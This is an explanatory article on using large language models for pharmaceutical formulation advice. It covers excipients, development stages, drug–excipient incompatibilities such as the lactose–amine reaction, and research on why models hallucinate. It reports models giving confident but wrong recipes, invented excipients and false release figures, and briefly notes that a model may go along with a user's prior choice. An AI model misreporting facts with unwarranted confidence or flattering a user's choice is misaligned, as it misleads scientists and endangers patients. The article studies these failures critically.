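# General-purpose language models and pharmaceutical formulation advice: wrong recommendations, how to detect them, and expert validation

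## What does a formulation scientist decide, and what is a language model asked to do?

Pharmaceutical formulation is the work of turning an active ingredient, the substance that gives a medicine its therapeutic effect, into a product that a factory can make and a patient can take. All the other ingredients are called excipients. A formulation consists of the ingredients, their amounts, and the process that turns them into a tablet, a syrup or some other dosage form. Formulation scientists have begun to put their questions to large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. For example, *FormuLLA* (Okubena, Mohammed and Elbadawi, 2026) trained several models to suggest recipes for 3D-printed medicines, and one request in its training data is "Recommend excipients for 20 w/w% Ciprofloxacin". Ciprofloxacin is an antibiotic, and "20 w/w%" means that it makes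 up 20% of the product by weight. The answer in the training data gives two polymers for the rest, 60% polycaprolactone and 20% polyethylene glycol, and adds that the mixture is printable.

A formulation scientist could not responsibly answer that question, because it leaves out the dose in milligrams, how fast the drug should be released, who will take it and how long the product must keep. In *FormuLLA*, the question did not need to specify the dosage form because every recipe in the data was for printing. In an ordinary chatbot, the same question could refer to a tablet, a suspension or an ointment.

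### What the excipients do

Most of a tablet is often not drug at all. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published a model application for a generic medicine, FDA's *Example Quality Overall Summary*, built around a fictional antidepressant called ersatzine. The data are invented, but the recipe is a conventional one:

| Ingredient | Function | mg per tablet | % by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
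| Ersatzine | Active ingredient | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| Lactose monohydrate | Filler | 160.00 | 66.67 |
| Microcrystalline cellulose | Filler | 61.61 | 25.67 |
| Povidone | Binder | 7.20 | 3.00 |
| Crospovidone | Disintegrant | 7.20 | 3.00 |
| Magnesium stearate | Lubricant | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| FD&C Blue #2 | Colorant | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Two milligrams of powder would make a tablet too small to handle, so fillers add bulk. The binder holds the tablet together after compression. The review *Controlled Drug Delivery Systems* explains that the disintegrant breaks the tablet into fragments after the patient swallows it, so that the drug can dissolve. Much of the formulator's job is finding amounts of these ingredients that keep the tablet intact in the bottle but let it break apart in the stomach.

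Lubricants keep the powder from sticking to the punches and the die (the cavity that shapes the tablet) as it rubs against them under high pressure. The usual choice is magnesium stearate, but it can reduce the strength of the tablet and impair its disintegration, according to *Utilization and Evaluation of Rice Bran and Rice Bran Wax*, a study of possible substitutes. Glidants, such as colloidal silicon dioxide, help the powder flow into the press.

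Lornoxicam, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, has a half-life of only three to five hours, so patients on ordinary tablets may need repeated doses. A sustained-release tablet slows the drug's release by mixing it with a polymer such as hydroxypropyl methylcellulose (HPMC). *AI-Assisted Pharmaceutical Formulation Design* (Abdulkarim, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes how water wets the surface, the polymer swells into a gel, and the dissolved drug diffuses out through the gel, which itself gradually relaxes and erodes. HPMC comes in many grades, and a more viscous grade or a larger amount generally gives a denser gel and slower release. A usable instruction therefore has to specify both the grade and the amount.

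Liquid medicines need different ingredients. A solvent carries the drug, often with a co-solvent to keep it dissolved, and a preservative limits the growth of microbes. More preservative is not always safer. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017), an agreement between drug regulators, developers should use the lowest concentration that works throughout the shelf life. They should also show by experiment that the lowest permitted level still controls microbes.

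One excipient can also serve several functions. Starch can be a binder or a disintegrant, and a column in the trade journal PharmTech on common faults in generic-drug applications tells companies to justify whichever function they intend. Microcrystalline cellulose is a filler in FDA's table and a binder in the list that Abdulkarim and colleagues gave to their chatbots. Both labels are correct, so a list of excipients without their functions and amounts is only a partial answer.

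### The order of work

The work starts with preformulation, the measurement of the drug's own properties. In FDA's example, the results constrain the later decisions. Ersatzine dissolves poorly, and much less at the pH of the intestine (under 0.001 mg per millilitre) than in strong acid (0.10 mg per millilitre). It exists in two crystal forms, one of which degrades much faster than the other. It breaks down in light, and as a fine powder it clumps and flows badly.

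The scientist next chooses the dosage form and lists what the product has to achieve. A company copying an existing tablet has little choice about the form, but it still has to set targets. Here the solubility figures are a reason to aim for a tablet that dissolves fast, before the drug reaches the less acidic parts of the gut. Because the powder flows badly, the fictional company uses wet granulation instead of pressing the dry powder directly. It sprays a suspension of the drug onto the excipients, dries the resulting granules and presses them into tablets.

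Compatibility screening then tests for incompatibilities, which are chemical or physical interactions between ingredients that harm stability, performance or safety. The company seals blends of one part drug to a hundred parts of a single excipient in vials and keeps them at 50 °C and 75% relative humidity for three weeks. Afterwards, between 96.5% and 98.0% of the drug remains in every vial, compared with 97.0% in the vial with no excipient, so none of the listed excipients seems to degrade the drug.

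The company then makes 17 prototype blends in 2 kg batches, varying the binder, the disintegrant, the lubricant and the ratio of the two fillers. All 17 give acceptable tablets. The disintegrant matters most. Below about 2.5%, the tablet no longer releases 80% of its drug within half an hour. Real prototypes can fail. *Innovative Galenic Formulation of Prussian Blue Tablets* describes starting with two standard fillers, mannitol and microcrystalline cellulose, chosen after an extensive literature review. The mannitol had to be dropped because the directly compressed tablets were too soft.

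Stability studies store the packaged product and test it at intervals. In the FDA example, 12 weeks of data at 40 °C and 12 months at 25 °C support a tentative shelf life of two years, which the company must still confirm in real time. Scale-up takes the process from 2 kg to 48 kg and then 480 kg. A recipe that worked in the small mixer may behave differently in the large one, and the European Medicines Agency asks companies in its guideline to discuss that risk openly. The stages overlap in practice, and a bad result at any of them sends people back to an earlier one.

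A language model's recipe usually enters this sequence just before the first prototypes. The user has to give the model the preformulation results, and often does not. The prototypes and all later steps test the recipe.

### Why people want the help

Formulation scientists have traditionally chosen excipients using screening experiments, prior knowledge and pharmacopoeias (the official books of drug standards), according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmaceutical Formulation and Dosage Calculations* (Joshi and Sheth, 2025). The number of possible combinations makes this difficult. The dataset behind *FormuLLA* contains more than 276 excipients, and choosing five from 276 allows almost 13 billion combinations, even before considering amounts and processes. An expert can immediately rule out most of them, such as a combination of five lubricants, but there are still far more sensible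 combinations than any laboratory can make.

But there is little data on most individual drugs. The same dataset has over 1,400 formulations of about 61 drugs, but paracetamol accounts for 471 of them and theophylline for 112, which leaves roughly 14 for each of the others. *LLMs as Virtual Instruments for Drug Formulation*, by Craig, Tom and colleagues, uses a public collection on self-emulsifying systems, which are mixtures of oils and surfactants that carry poorly soluble drugs as fine droplets. Its compilers screened 307 articles and collected 668 formulations of 20 drugs, but a quarter of the formulations have no droplet size.

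Conventional machine learning struggles with so little data, and it tends to predict a property, such as whether a formulation will print, from a finished composition. Okubena and colleagues point out that formulators would rather name the drug and get the composition. A language model can take the drug name and propose a composition, using whatever it has learned from the written literature.

### How a language model produces an answer

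Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text. According to *Pharmacometrics in the Age of Large Language Models*, this text includes web pages, scientific literature and program code. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it is good at assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To answer a question, the software repeatedly runs the model, picks a likely token and adds it to the text. After "magnesium stearate:" a figure like 0.5% or 1% gets a high probability because many written recipes have such a figure there. This process includes no laboratory measurements and does not force the percentages in a recipe to add up to 100.

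A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes it take less probable ones more often, which is better suited to writing poetry than to formulating tablets. Okubena and colleagues warn that too much randomness can produce chemically implausible combinations. People who use a chatbot through its website generally cannot change the setting, and Abdulkarim and colleagues could not. Many recent models also use the same token-by-token process to write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer, and some let the user choose how much.

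Four kinds of system use this process, and they differ in what the model has to go on.

A bare chatbot can draw only on its parameters and what the user types. Abdulkarim and colleagues tested two of them, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Their prompt included the dose, the permitted excipients, limits on tablet weight and lubricant, the manufacturing method, and the release data of a marketed product to imitate. Craig and colleagues went further and added up to twenty worked examples to the prompt, which does not change the model's parameters.

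Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This can take little computation. Okubena and colleagues adapted the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 to their printing recipes in under 15 minutes by training about 8 million added parameters and leaving the original parameters unchanged.

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or records and gives what it finds to the model before the model writes its answer. A natural source would be PharmDE, an expert system that judges the risk of incompatibility between drugs and excipients. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Advancements in Liquid Dosage Formulations* reports that PharmDE holds sixty rules and 532 data points from 228 papers.

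An agent is a model that can operate other software. It might query a database, run a calculation, read the result and choose the next step, repeating these steps several times before it answers. The fullest form of this is what Joshi and Sheth call a self-driving laboratory, in which the AI designs experiments, robots carry them out and the results shape the next round. The boundaries between these systems are loose, since a commercial chatbot that searches the web already does some retrieval.

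What users want from these systems varies, and so do the consequences of a mistake. Someone who is brainstorming ("which polymers could slow this drug down?") expects to discard most of the suggestions. A full composition, with every ingredient and amount, needs to be more reliable because somebody will use materials and spend days making it. A numerical prediction is riskier still if the user relies on it instead of taking the measurement. Abdulkarim and colleagues asked their chatbots what percentage of the drug each proposed tablet would have released at ten points between half an hour and 24 hours, and Craig and colleagues asked for droplet sizes. Users may also ask literature questions, such as whether the amount of povidone in a tablet stays below the level FDA lists for oral products. A user who looks up the answer can catch a mistake.

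### Hallucinations and implausible recommendations

A hallucination is model output that reads as fact but is false or has no support. An implausible recommendation is advice that conflicts with known chemistry, an ingredient's function or accepted limits, even if every ingredient in it is real.

A single answer can contain both a hallucination and a wrong recommendation. When Okubena and colleagues asked for excipients to go with 5% paracetamol, a fine-tuned version of BioGPT, a biomedical model that is tiny by current standards, hallucinated a substance called "Polyvinyl Carbate succinatesuccinatesuccinate". The recipe was also wrong, because it included this substance and two real ones at 5% each, which with the drug added up to 20% instead of 100%. The answer still ended with an assurance that the mixture was printable. These errors are easy to spot, but a stronger model's hallucination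 is likely to look more ordinary. For example, the model might recommend a sensible amount of magnesium stearate but support it with a reference to a journal article that does not exist.

A recommendation can also be implausible by the textbook and still work. All three of ChatGPT's sustained-release lornoxicam tablets used real ingredients, but they contained 4.7% of a disintegrant, which is meant to break tablets apart, in a product that depends on an intact gel. Abdulkarim and colleagues reasonably count this as a limitation of the models, but their own list of permitted excipients included the disintegrants, with a note that these help to release the drug. None of the tablets released its drug abruptly in the dissolution tests.

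## What makes a formulation recommendation chemically or pharmaceutically wrong?

A formulation recommendation can be wrong in about six ways. It may name an ingredient that does not exist, or give amounts that no product could have. Its ingredients may react with one another, or their functions may conflict. An ingredient may be unsuitable for the route, the dose or the patient. The recommendation may also look well supported but rest on a false property, number or citation. One answer can contain several of these errors, and some take much longer to notice than others. Breaking a rule of thumb, as ChatGPT's lornoxicam tablets did, does not by itself make a recommendation wrong.

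### Ingredients and amounts that cannot exist

Excipient names reuse the same parts, such as hydroxypropyl, methyl, cellulose, acetate and succinate, so a model that writes piece by piece can combine real parts into the name of an excipient that no supplier sells. BioGPT's repeated "succinate" was easy to spot, but the same model also gave Okubena and colleagues "Hydroxypropyl cellulose acetate succinate". A reader in a hurry would probably mistake this for hydroxypropyl methylcellulose acetate succinate, a common polymer.

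Simple arithmetic can detect impossible amounts. For a request about 5% paracetamol, a version of Mistral (a model about the size of Llama 2) listed polyvinyl alcohol at 0.15, talc at 0.02, triethyl citrate and magnesium stearate at 0.01 each, and the drug at 0.05. If these are fractions of the product, they add up to only 0.24, which leaves about three quarters of it unaccounted for. If they are grams, paracetamol makes up 21% of the mixture instead of 5%. The answer was nevertheless written in fluent English, and it said that a 3D printer could easily print the formulation.

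A wrong unit is harder to notice. In one BioGPT answer, "w/w%" was changed to "w/v%", or grams per 100 millilitres, which makes no sense for a solid filament. Both units make sense for a liquid, but the same percentage gives different amounts. For example, a syrup that weighs 1.2 grams per millilitre and should contain 10 grams of drug per 100 millilitres is 10% w/v but 8.3% w/w. A technician who used 10% w/w would make it 20% too strong.

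### Lactose and amine drugs

In a chemical incompatibility every ingredient is real, the total is 100%, and the mixture usually looks normal on the day someone makes it. Lactose is a good example because it is so ordinary. More than 60% of registered oral solid formulations contain it, according to *Impact of Lactose Phosphate Impurities on Lactose Crystallization*, so a language model has probably seen it in a great many recipes. But lactose reacts with many amines, a large class of drugs that contain a basic nitrogen atom. This is the Maillard reaction, which also browns bread. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Literature Review on Maillard Reaction Based on Milk Proteins and Carbohydrates*, divide it into stages, which for a drug and lactose run as follows:

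1. Lactose consists of a galactose unit and a glucose unit. The ring of the glucose unit can open and expose an aldehyde, a reactive group in which carbon has a double bond to oxygen. Chemists call a sugar that can do this a reducing sugar.
2. The drug's nitrogen attacks the aldehyde carbon. The two molecules join, lose water and form an unstable compound called a Schiff base. This step can still reverse.
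3. The atoms of the Schiff base rearrange into a more stable compound, the Amadori product. Preventing this step prevents everything after it.
4. The Amadori product loses water and breaks up, and the fragments eventually combine into large brown molecules.

Fluoxetine hydrochloride, the antidepressant best known as Prozac, is a well-studied case. Its nitrogen is a secondary amine, with two carbon groups and one hydrogen attached (a primary amine has one carbon group and two hydrogens). A secondary amine cannot form an ordinary Schiff base, but it can form a charged equivalent that rearranges in much the same way. *The Optimisation of Carrier Selection in Dry Powder Inhaler Formulation* lists both primary and secondary amines as reacting with anhydrous lactose in hot, humid storage.

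The hydrochloride form gives some protection because a nitrogen that holds an extra proton cannot attack the sugar. An alkaline excipient can remove that proton. Magnesium stearate, the most common lubricant, is alkaline, and Tamura, Ono and colleagues (2020) note in *Impact of Magnesium Stearate Content* that it can turn the salts of some drugs back into the free form. It may therefore help a drug react with one of the most common fillers.

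The reaction can go undetected for a long time, even in a marketed product. ADVANZ PHARMA makes tablets of two thyroid hormones, levothyroxine and liothyronine, with lactose. After introducing new analytical methods, the company found an unknown impurity at 1% or more from six months of storage onwards. Agarwal, Asif and colleagues (2022), all company employees, report in *Preclinical toxicological assessment of levothyroxine and liothyronine Maillard impurities* that the impurity came from the hormones reacting with lactose.

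### Aspirin and magnesium stearate

Water breaks the ester bond in aspirin, producing salicylic acid and acetic acid. This reaction, called hydrolysis, is faster in alkaline conditions. Even a powder that looks dry holds some moisture, and that moisture becomes alkaline where it touches magnesium stearate, so the aspirin next to it breaks down faster.

Tamura and colleagues measured how much faster. They mixed aspirin with mannitol and between 0% and 4% magnesium stearate, kept the powders for up to ten days at 35 to 50 °C and at roughly 10% to 75% relative humidity, and fitted this equation to the results:

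ln k = ln A − Eₐ/(RT) + B × H + C × M

Here k is the rate of breakdown, T the absolute temperature, R the gas constant, H the relative humidity in percent and M the percentage of magnesium stearate. The other four letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. C is 0.4465, so each additional 1% of magnesium stearate multiplies the rate by about 1.6, and going from none to 4% multiplies it by about six. B is 0.0227, so raising humidity from 30% to 75% multiplies the rate by about 2.8. Temperature has the largest effect. The fitted Eₐ of 54.4 kilocalories per mole implies that breakdown is about 15 times as fast at 50 °C as at 40 °C.

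The equation accounts for 96% of the variation in ln k, compared with 85% without the magnesium stearate term, and its predictions agreed well with six months of measurements at 25 °C. But all the magnesium stearate came from one lot, and the researchers suspect that other lots would behave somewhat differently. The alkaline explanation is an inference from a separate experiment, in which dissolved aspirin broke down quickly in alkaline solutions.

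The breakdown products matter as well as the lost drug. *The stability of pharmaceutical powders*, a doctoral thesis (Mroso, 1982), reported that magnesium stearate in aspirin powder led to products that could provoke an immune reaction. A model that recommends 1% magnesium stearate for an aspirin tablet is repeating the usual tablet recipe, but the ingredient is a poor choice for this drug.

### Peroxides in povidone and other polymers

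Some excipients contain reactive impurities that don't appear on any ingredient list. Povidone, polyethylene glycol and polysorbates (surfactants that help oil and water mix) contain traces of peroxides, compounds with a weak bond between two oxygen atoms. The review *Oxidation of Drugs during Drug Product Development* describes two ways these peroxides can damage a drug.

In the simpler reaction, hydrogen peroxide transfers an oxygen atom directly to a susceptible part of the drug. In sildenafil (Viagra), for example, it oxidizes one of the nitrogen atoms to form an N-oxide.

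The other way is a chain reaction. A peroxide meets a trace of iron or copper and splits into radicals, which are fragments with an unpaired electron. A radical pulls a hydrogen atom off a drug molecule, turning that molecule into a radical too. The new radical picks up oxygen from the air and then pulls a hydrogen atom off another drug molecule, continuing the chain. One initial radical can lead to hundreds of damaged molecules.

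The review cites measurements of peroxides in several lots of each excipient. Povidone averaged 250 parts per million (ppm) and ranged from 120 to 380. Polyethylene glycol 400 averaged 75 ppm and polysorbate 80 averaged 50 ppm, but individual lots of polysorbate 80 ranged from 6 to 160.

These amounts are often harmless for a high-dose drug but can matter for a low-dose one. The fictional ersatzine tablet contains 2 mg of drug and 7.2 mg of povidone, which at 250 ppm contains 1.8 micrograms of peroxide. If all of it were hydrogen peroxide and the drug had a molecular mass of 400, there would be about one peroxide molecule for every hundred drug molecules, enough to oxidise roughly 1% of the dose by direct attack. With 200 mg of drug and the same amount of povidone, the figure would be 0.01%. This is a rough estimate, since much of the peroxide in povidone is attached to the polymer and reacts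 at a different rate.

Pharmacopoeias typically allow about 400 ppm of peroxide in povidone, but Saraf, Kushwah and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Hydrogen Peroxide in PVP and PVPVA Using 1H qNMR Spectroscopy*, point to documented cases of drugs oxidising in povidone formulations below that limit. Polyethylene glycol can also deteriorate with age. *A Novel Testing Approach for Oxidative Degradation Dependent Incompatibility* describes how oxygen cuts its chains into shorter ones and releases small organic impurities.

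A model might then recommend an antioxidant, which is sensible but can make oxidation worse. EDTA, a common additive, binds metals and so should stop the chain reaction from starting. But in water containing iron, it forms a complex that speeds up radical production. The review on oxidation cautions against assuming the same happens in a tablet without testing it.

### Why "incompatible" is seldom absolute

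Moisture can speed up some of these reactions and slow others. Humid storage speeds up the hydrolysis of aspirin and generally favours the Maillard reaction, although most of Xiang and colleagues' figures on water come from foods. However, the oxidation review describes experiments in which peroxides in povidone increased at low humidity and high temperature, and it recommends storing povidone at 32% relative humidity. Saraf and colleagues likewise found more peroxide in drier samples of copovidone, a related polymer. Advice to keep a product dry is therefore good for aspirin but doubtful for an easily oxidised drug in a povidone formulation.

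A reaction between a drug and an excipient may be visible only when the mixture is heated. *Thermal Compatibility of New ACEI Derivatives with Popular Excipients* reports that mixtures of a new amine compound with lactose or glucose changed colour only at elevated temperatures. It still advises caution with these sugars, because a medicine may get hot during transport or in a patient's home.

The grade of an excipient also matters, and a recommendation that just reads "lactose" doesn't specify it. Milling or fast drying can leave some lactose amorphous, meaning its molecules have no regular crystal order. According to *Complexities related to the amorphous content of lactose carriers*, amorphous lactose is the most reactive form and can hold a hundred times as much free moisture as crystalline lactose. None of the five major pharmacopoeias the review examined requires a test for amorphous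 lactose. The amount also falls over time as the material crystallises, so a factory measurement may be out of date by the time somebody uses the powder. Among the copovidone samples, one manufacturer's "ultra" grade had markedly less hydrogen peroxide than its normal grade.

A substitute excipient can also interact with the drug. In *DSC, FT-IR and NIR with Chemometric Assessment Using PCA and HCA*, researchers mixed the diabetes drug linagliptin separately with lactose, mannitol, magnesium stearate and povidone. All four interacted with the drug, even though mannitol is a standard replacement for lactose because it cannot expose an aldehyde group. Some interactions appeared without added heat or humidity. Even microcrystalline cellulose has a few reducing sugar ends, and the drug candidate edivoxetine degraded by reacting with these or with leftover glucose.

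A company may also judge a reaction acceptable. ADVANZ PHARMA tested the lactose impurities from its thyroid tablets in bacteria and rats, found no mutations and no general toxicity at up to about 120 times the maximum human exposure, and proposed allowing up to 8% of the impurity for levothyroxine and 6% for liothyronine. The company was defending its own product, and its proposal addresses toxicity but not the loss of hormone to the reaction. Still, "lactose is incompatible with amines" is too crude a rule. A useful statement gives the drug, the grade, the conditions and the amount of degradation over a stated time.

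### Functions that conflict

Two ingredients can be chemically stable together and still interfere with each other's function, as a disintegrant might in a sustained-release tablet. Magnesium stearate lubricates the powder with a greasy film, but the same film keeps particles from bonding to each other and keeps water out. Moreton notes in *Magnesium Stearate* that the risk of soft tablets and slow dissolution grows during scale-up.

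In *Investigating In Vitro and Ex Vivo Properties of Artemether/Lumefantrine Double-Fixed Dose Combination*, a study of an antimalarial tablet, powder without magnesium stearate stuck to the punches and gave tablets of uneven weight. Adding either 1% or 1.25% gave acceptable weights, but the higher amount made the tablets noticeably more likely to crumble. This conflict depends on the amounts and the mixing time, so a list of correct functions ("binder", "lubricant") cannot reveal it.

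### Wrong for the route, the dose or the patient

An excipient that suits a tablet may be wrong for an inhaler. Many inhalers use lactose particles to carry the drug, and the drug has to come loose from them when the patient breathes in. If amorphous lactose on the surface absorbs water and crystallises, it can make the drug particles clump together. The review of lactose carriers cites two asthma inhalers, the Symbicort Turbuhaler and the Seretide Diskus, that delivered their drug much less efficiently after storage at 40 °C and 75% humidity. The same surface change might not matter in a tablet.

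An excipient that is acceptable in one tablet a day can be unacceptable in eight, because the patient swallows eight times as much of it. Whether an excipient is acceptable also depends on the patient. *Lactose*, a review, reports that about 20% of prescription medicines contain lactose and discusses substitutes for people who cannot digest it. Without information about the patient, a model has no basis for choosing between lactose and a substitute.

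The worst errors of this kind involve diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. In 1937 the American company S. E. Massengill wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, and its chemist found that the drug dissolved well in diethylene glycol. The company checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people.

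The recent poisonings were caused by contamination. In 2022, children in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan died after taking syrups that contained diethylene glycol or the related ethylene glycol, and the World Health Organization counted more than 300 deaths. Another contaminated syrup killed at least 20 children in India in 2025. The permitted solvents propylene glycol and glycerin can contain these poisons, so a syrup made from a correct recipe can still be lethal. Language models played no part in the poisonings of 1937, 2022 or 2025.

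### False support

A false property, number or citation may not change the recipe, but it can lead someone to skip a measurement. Chatbots gave release figures with their lornoxicam tablet formulations, and Abdulkarim and colleagues found that these figures were off by 38% to 60% on average. If nobody had made the tablets, the figures could have been accepted in place of a measurement.

Human sources can also give false support to a recommendation. In the oxidation review, when suppliers' certificates gave an excipient's peroxide content, the figure was lower than what the researchers measured. The review *Lactose* says lactose has "chemical inertia", which is a fair description for many drugs but not for amines. A language model that repeats the phrase for an amine drug is misapplying a published generalization rather than inventing a claim.

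The following recommendation is a constructed example, not the output of any model. It answers a request for a filler for a tablet containing 20 mg of fluoxetine hydrochloride.

| Sentence in the constructed recommendation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lactose is one of the most widely used tablet fillers. | True | Most registered oral solid formulations contain it. |
| It is chemically inert and will not affect fluoxetine. | False | Lactose is a reducing sugar and fluoxetine is an amine. |
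| The Maillard reaction is a concern only for primary amines, and fluoxetine is a secondary amine. | False | Fluoxetine is a secondary amine, but secondary amines react too. |
| For extra security, choose anhydrous lactose, which formulators prefer for moisture-sensitive drugs. | Misleading | The preference is real, but anhydrous lactose is still a reducing sugar. |
| Levothyroxine, another amine, is available in tablets with lactose. | Misleading | It is, and those tablets formed at least 1% of a Maillard impurity. |
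| Add 1% magnesium stearate as the lubricant. | Misleading | The amount is normal, but an alkaline lubricant may make the reaction faster. |
| If the blend stays white for a month at room temperature, the ingredients are compatible. | False | The reaction can take longer to show, and colour may change only with heat. |

Only one sentence in the answer is entirely true, but nearly all of them contain something a reader could confirm. The advice about anhydrous lactose is close to a correct remark about moisture-sensitive drugs in *Characterization of Solid-State Complexities in Pharmaceutical Materials via Stimulated Raman Scattering Microscopy*. A reader who checked only that advice would find it confirmed and might trust the rest. A better answer would name the amine problem first, propose a filler such as mannitol, and consider lactose only with stability data for this drug.

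### Unusual or implausible?

Reviewers who rejected every formulation that looked strange would also reject good ideas. *The initial pharmaceutical development of an artesunate/amodiaquine oral formulation* describes a malaria tablet that combined the two drugs with 17% calcium carbonate. The team added the carbonate to neutralise hydrochloric acid, which breaks down artesunate rapidly and which amodiaquine might release. They also tried sodium bicarbonate, but it precipitated during the dissolution test. In storage at 40 °C and 75% humidity, the calcium carbonate delayed the breakdown but did not prevent it. The proposal was inadequate on its own but plausible, because it used known chemistry to address an identified problem and a three-month test could show whether it worked.

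Mistral's recipe that adds up to 0.24 needs no such test. The lactose recommendation for fluoxetine is less clear, because lactose is a very conventional ingredient and a manufacturer might conceivably make the formulation work by tightly controlling moisture. The recommendation is implausible as written because its reasoning wrongly rules out a known reaction instead of addressing it. A model can produce a fluent reason for almost any ingredient, so the reason needs checking as much as the recipe does.

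A formulation can be workable even when the reason for an ingredient isn't given. One formulation in Okubena and colleagues' training data combines 25% paracetamol with 60% HPMC, 5% polyethylene glycol and 10% methylparaben. Methylparaben is a preservative that formulators normally use at a fraction of a percent, and a dry filament hardly needs one. Yet the data list the mixture as printable, with a good filament, probably because methylparaben acts as a plasticiser, softening the polymer when heated. A successful print does not show whether a patient should swallow that much methylparaben.

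## Why do language models give wrong formulation advice with confidence?

A model may wrongly call lactose inert in a fluoxetine tablet because its training data contained no useful text about the two. It may also have failed to apply chemistry that was in the data, or agreed with a user who had already chosen lactose. Separately, models sound confident because developers mostly grade them in ways that reward firm answers. Publishing more stability data would help fill gaps in the training data but do little about the other causes.

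### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument about missing knowledge. The same group, three of whom worked at OpenAI, revised it for the journal *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The argument is about a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained further as an assistant.

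A base model assigns a probability to every statement, so someone could use it to sort true statements from false ones by accepting those above a certain probability and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model writes false statements is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes. Sorting fails for facts that follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday, so if the training text never gives it, the right date looks no more likely than the 364 wrong ones.

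For facts of this kind, they show that the following holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of those examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training text. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is small when the model's probabilities match how often such statements occur in the text.

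The singleton rate matters because, as Alan Turing showed, the fraction of items that appear once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. A text with many facts mentioned only once is therefore a sign of many more facts that it never mentions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a simpler version that included neither prompts nor the option of answering "I don't know".

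Suppose the training text contains a million statements about how much of a drug remains after four weeks in a blend with a particular excipient. Each gives one of 1,000 possible percentages, so every question has 999 wrong answers. Of these statements, 700,000 repeat results for familiar pairs such as aspirin and magnesium stearate, and 300,000 concern pairs that appear only once. The singleton rate is therefore 0.3, 2/E is 0.002 and the term with N is 0.118. If δ is zero and people ask about pairs in the same proportions as they appear in the text, the model must give a wrong figure at least 18% of the time.

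With 10,000 statements and the same singleton rate, the term with N rises to 0.90 and the bound drops below zero, so it is uninformative. PharmDE, the expert system for drug–excipient risks, has only 532 data points. The bound is also uninformative for a yes-or-no question ("is it compatible?"), because E is then 1 and 2/E is 2. The theorem therefore describes a mechanism for formulation errors but gives no usable estimate of how common they are.

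The argument also assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact has one correct wording, and that the answers are random and independent of each other. Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real text to lead to more wrong answers. For compatibility, though, the assumption of randomness is too pessimistic. Lactose's reaction with amines follows a chemical pattern, and a model that has learned the pattern can be right about an amine drug absent from its training data. The argument applies better to details such as the exact percentage lost in three weeks or the peroxide content of one lot of povidone.

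Invented references need a different explanation. Web pages, CVs and later articles repeat the titles of published papers, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models are known for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished AI system. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but few formulators would find it useful.

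### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

After the first stage of training, developers train the model further as an assistant, when they could teach it to abstain if it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

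Ranking models only by how many questions they answer correctly can favor a model that gives far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%. A formulator would be much safer with GPT-5-mini because it declined to answer most of the questions it didn't get right.

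The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to announce the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

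p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. Take a model with a 60% chance of being right about a drug and an excipient. Under ordinary scoring an answer is worth 0.6 points on average and silence is worth nothing. With the penalty, the same answer is worth −0.6, and the model does better to abstain.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told the models how answers would be scored. The models generally abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by refusing every question. These were trivia questions, and stronger models have come out since, but the results suggest that telling a chatbot to answer only if it is sure may not be enough.

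This second argument is less rigorous than the theorem. The group did not compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules. OpenAI acknowledges in its plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The effect depends on developers choosing data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, which seems very likely but is hard for outsiders to measure.

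Pharmacy tests have the same design. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five chatbots the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam in April 2026, with a prompt that allowed them to answer only with the letters of the chosen options. On the 120-question paper that covers medicinal chemistry and pharmaceutics, ChatGPT 5.4 scored 67%, while DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi 2.6, Qwen 3.5 and Doubao 2.0 scored between 88% and 90%. The questions were in Chinese and each model answered once, so the ranking may not hold in other languages or over repeated runs.

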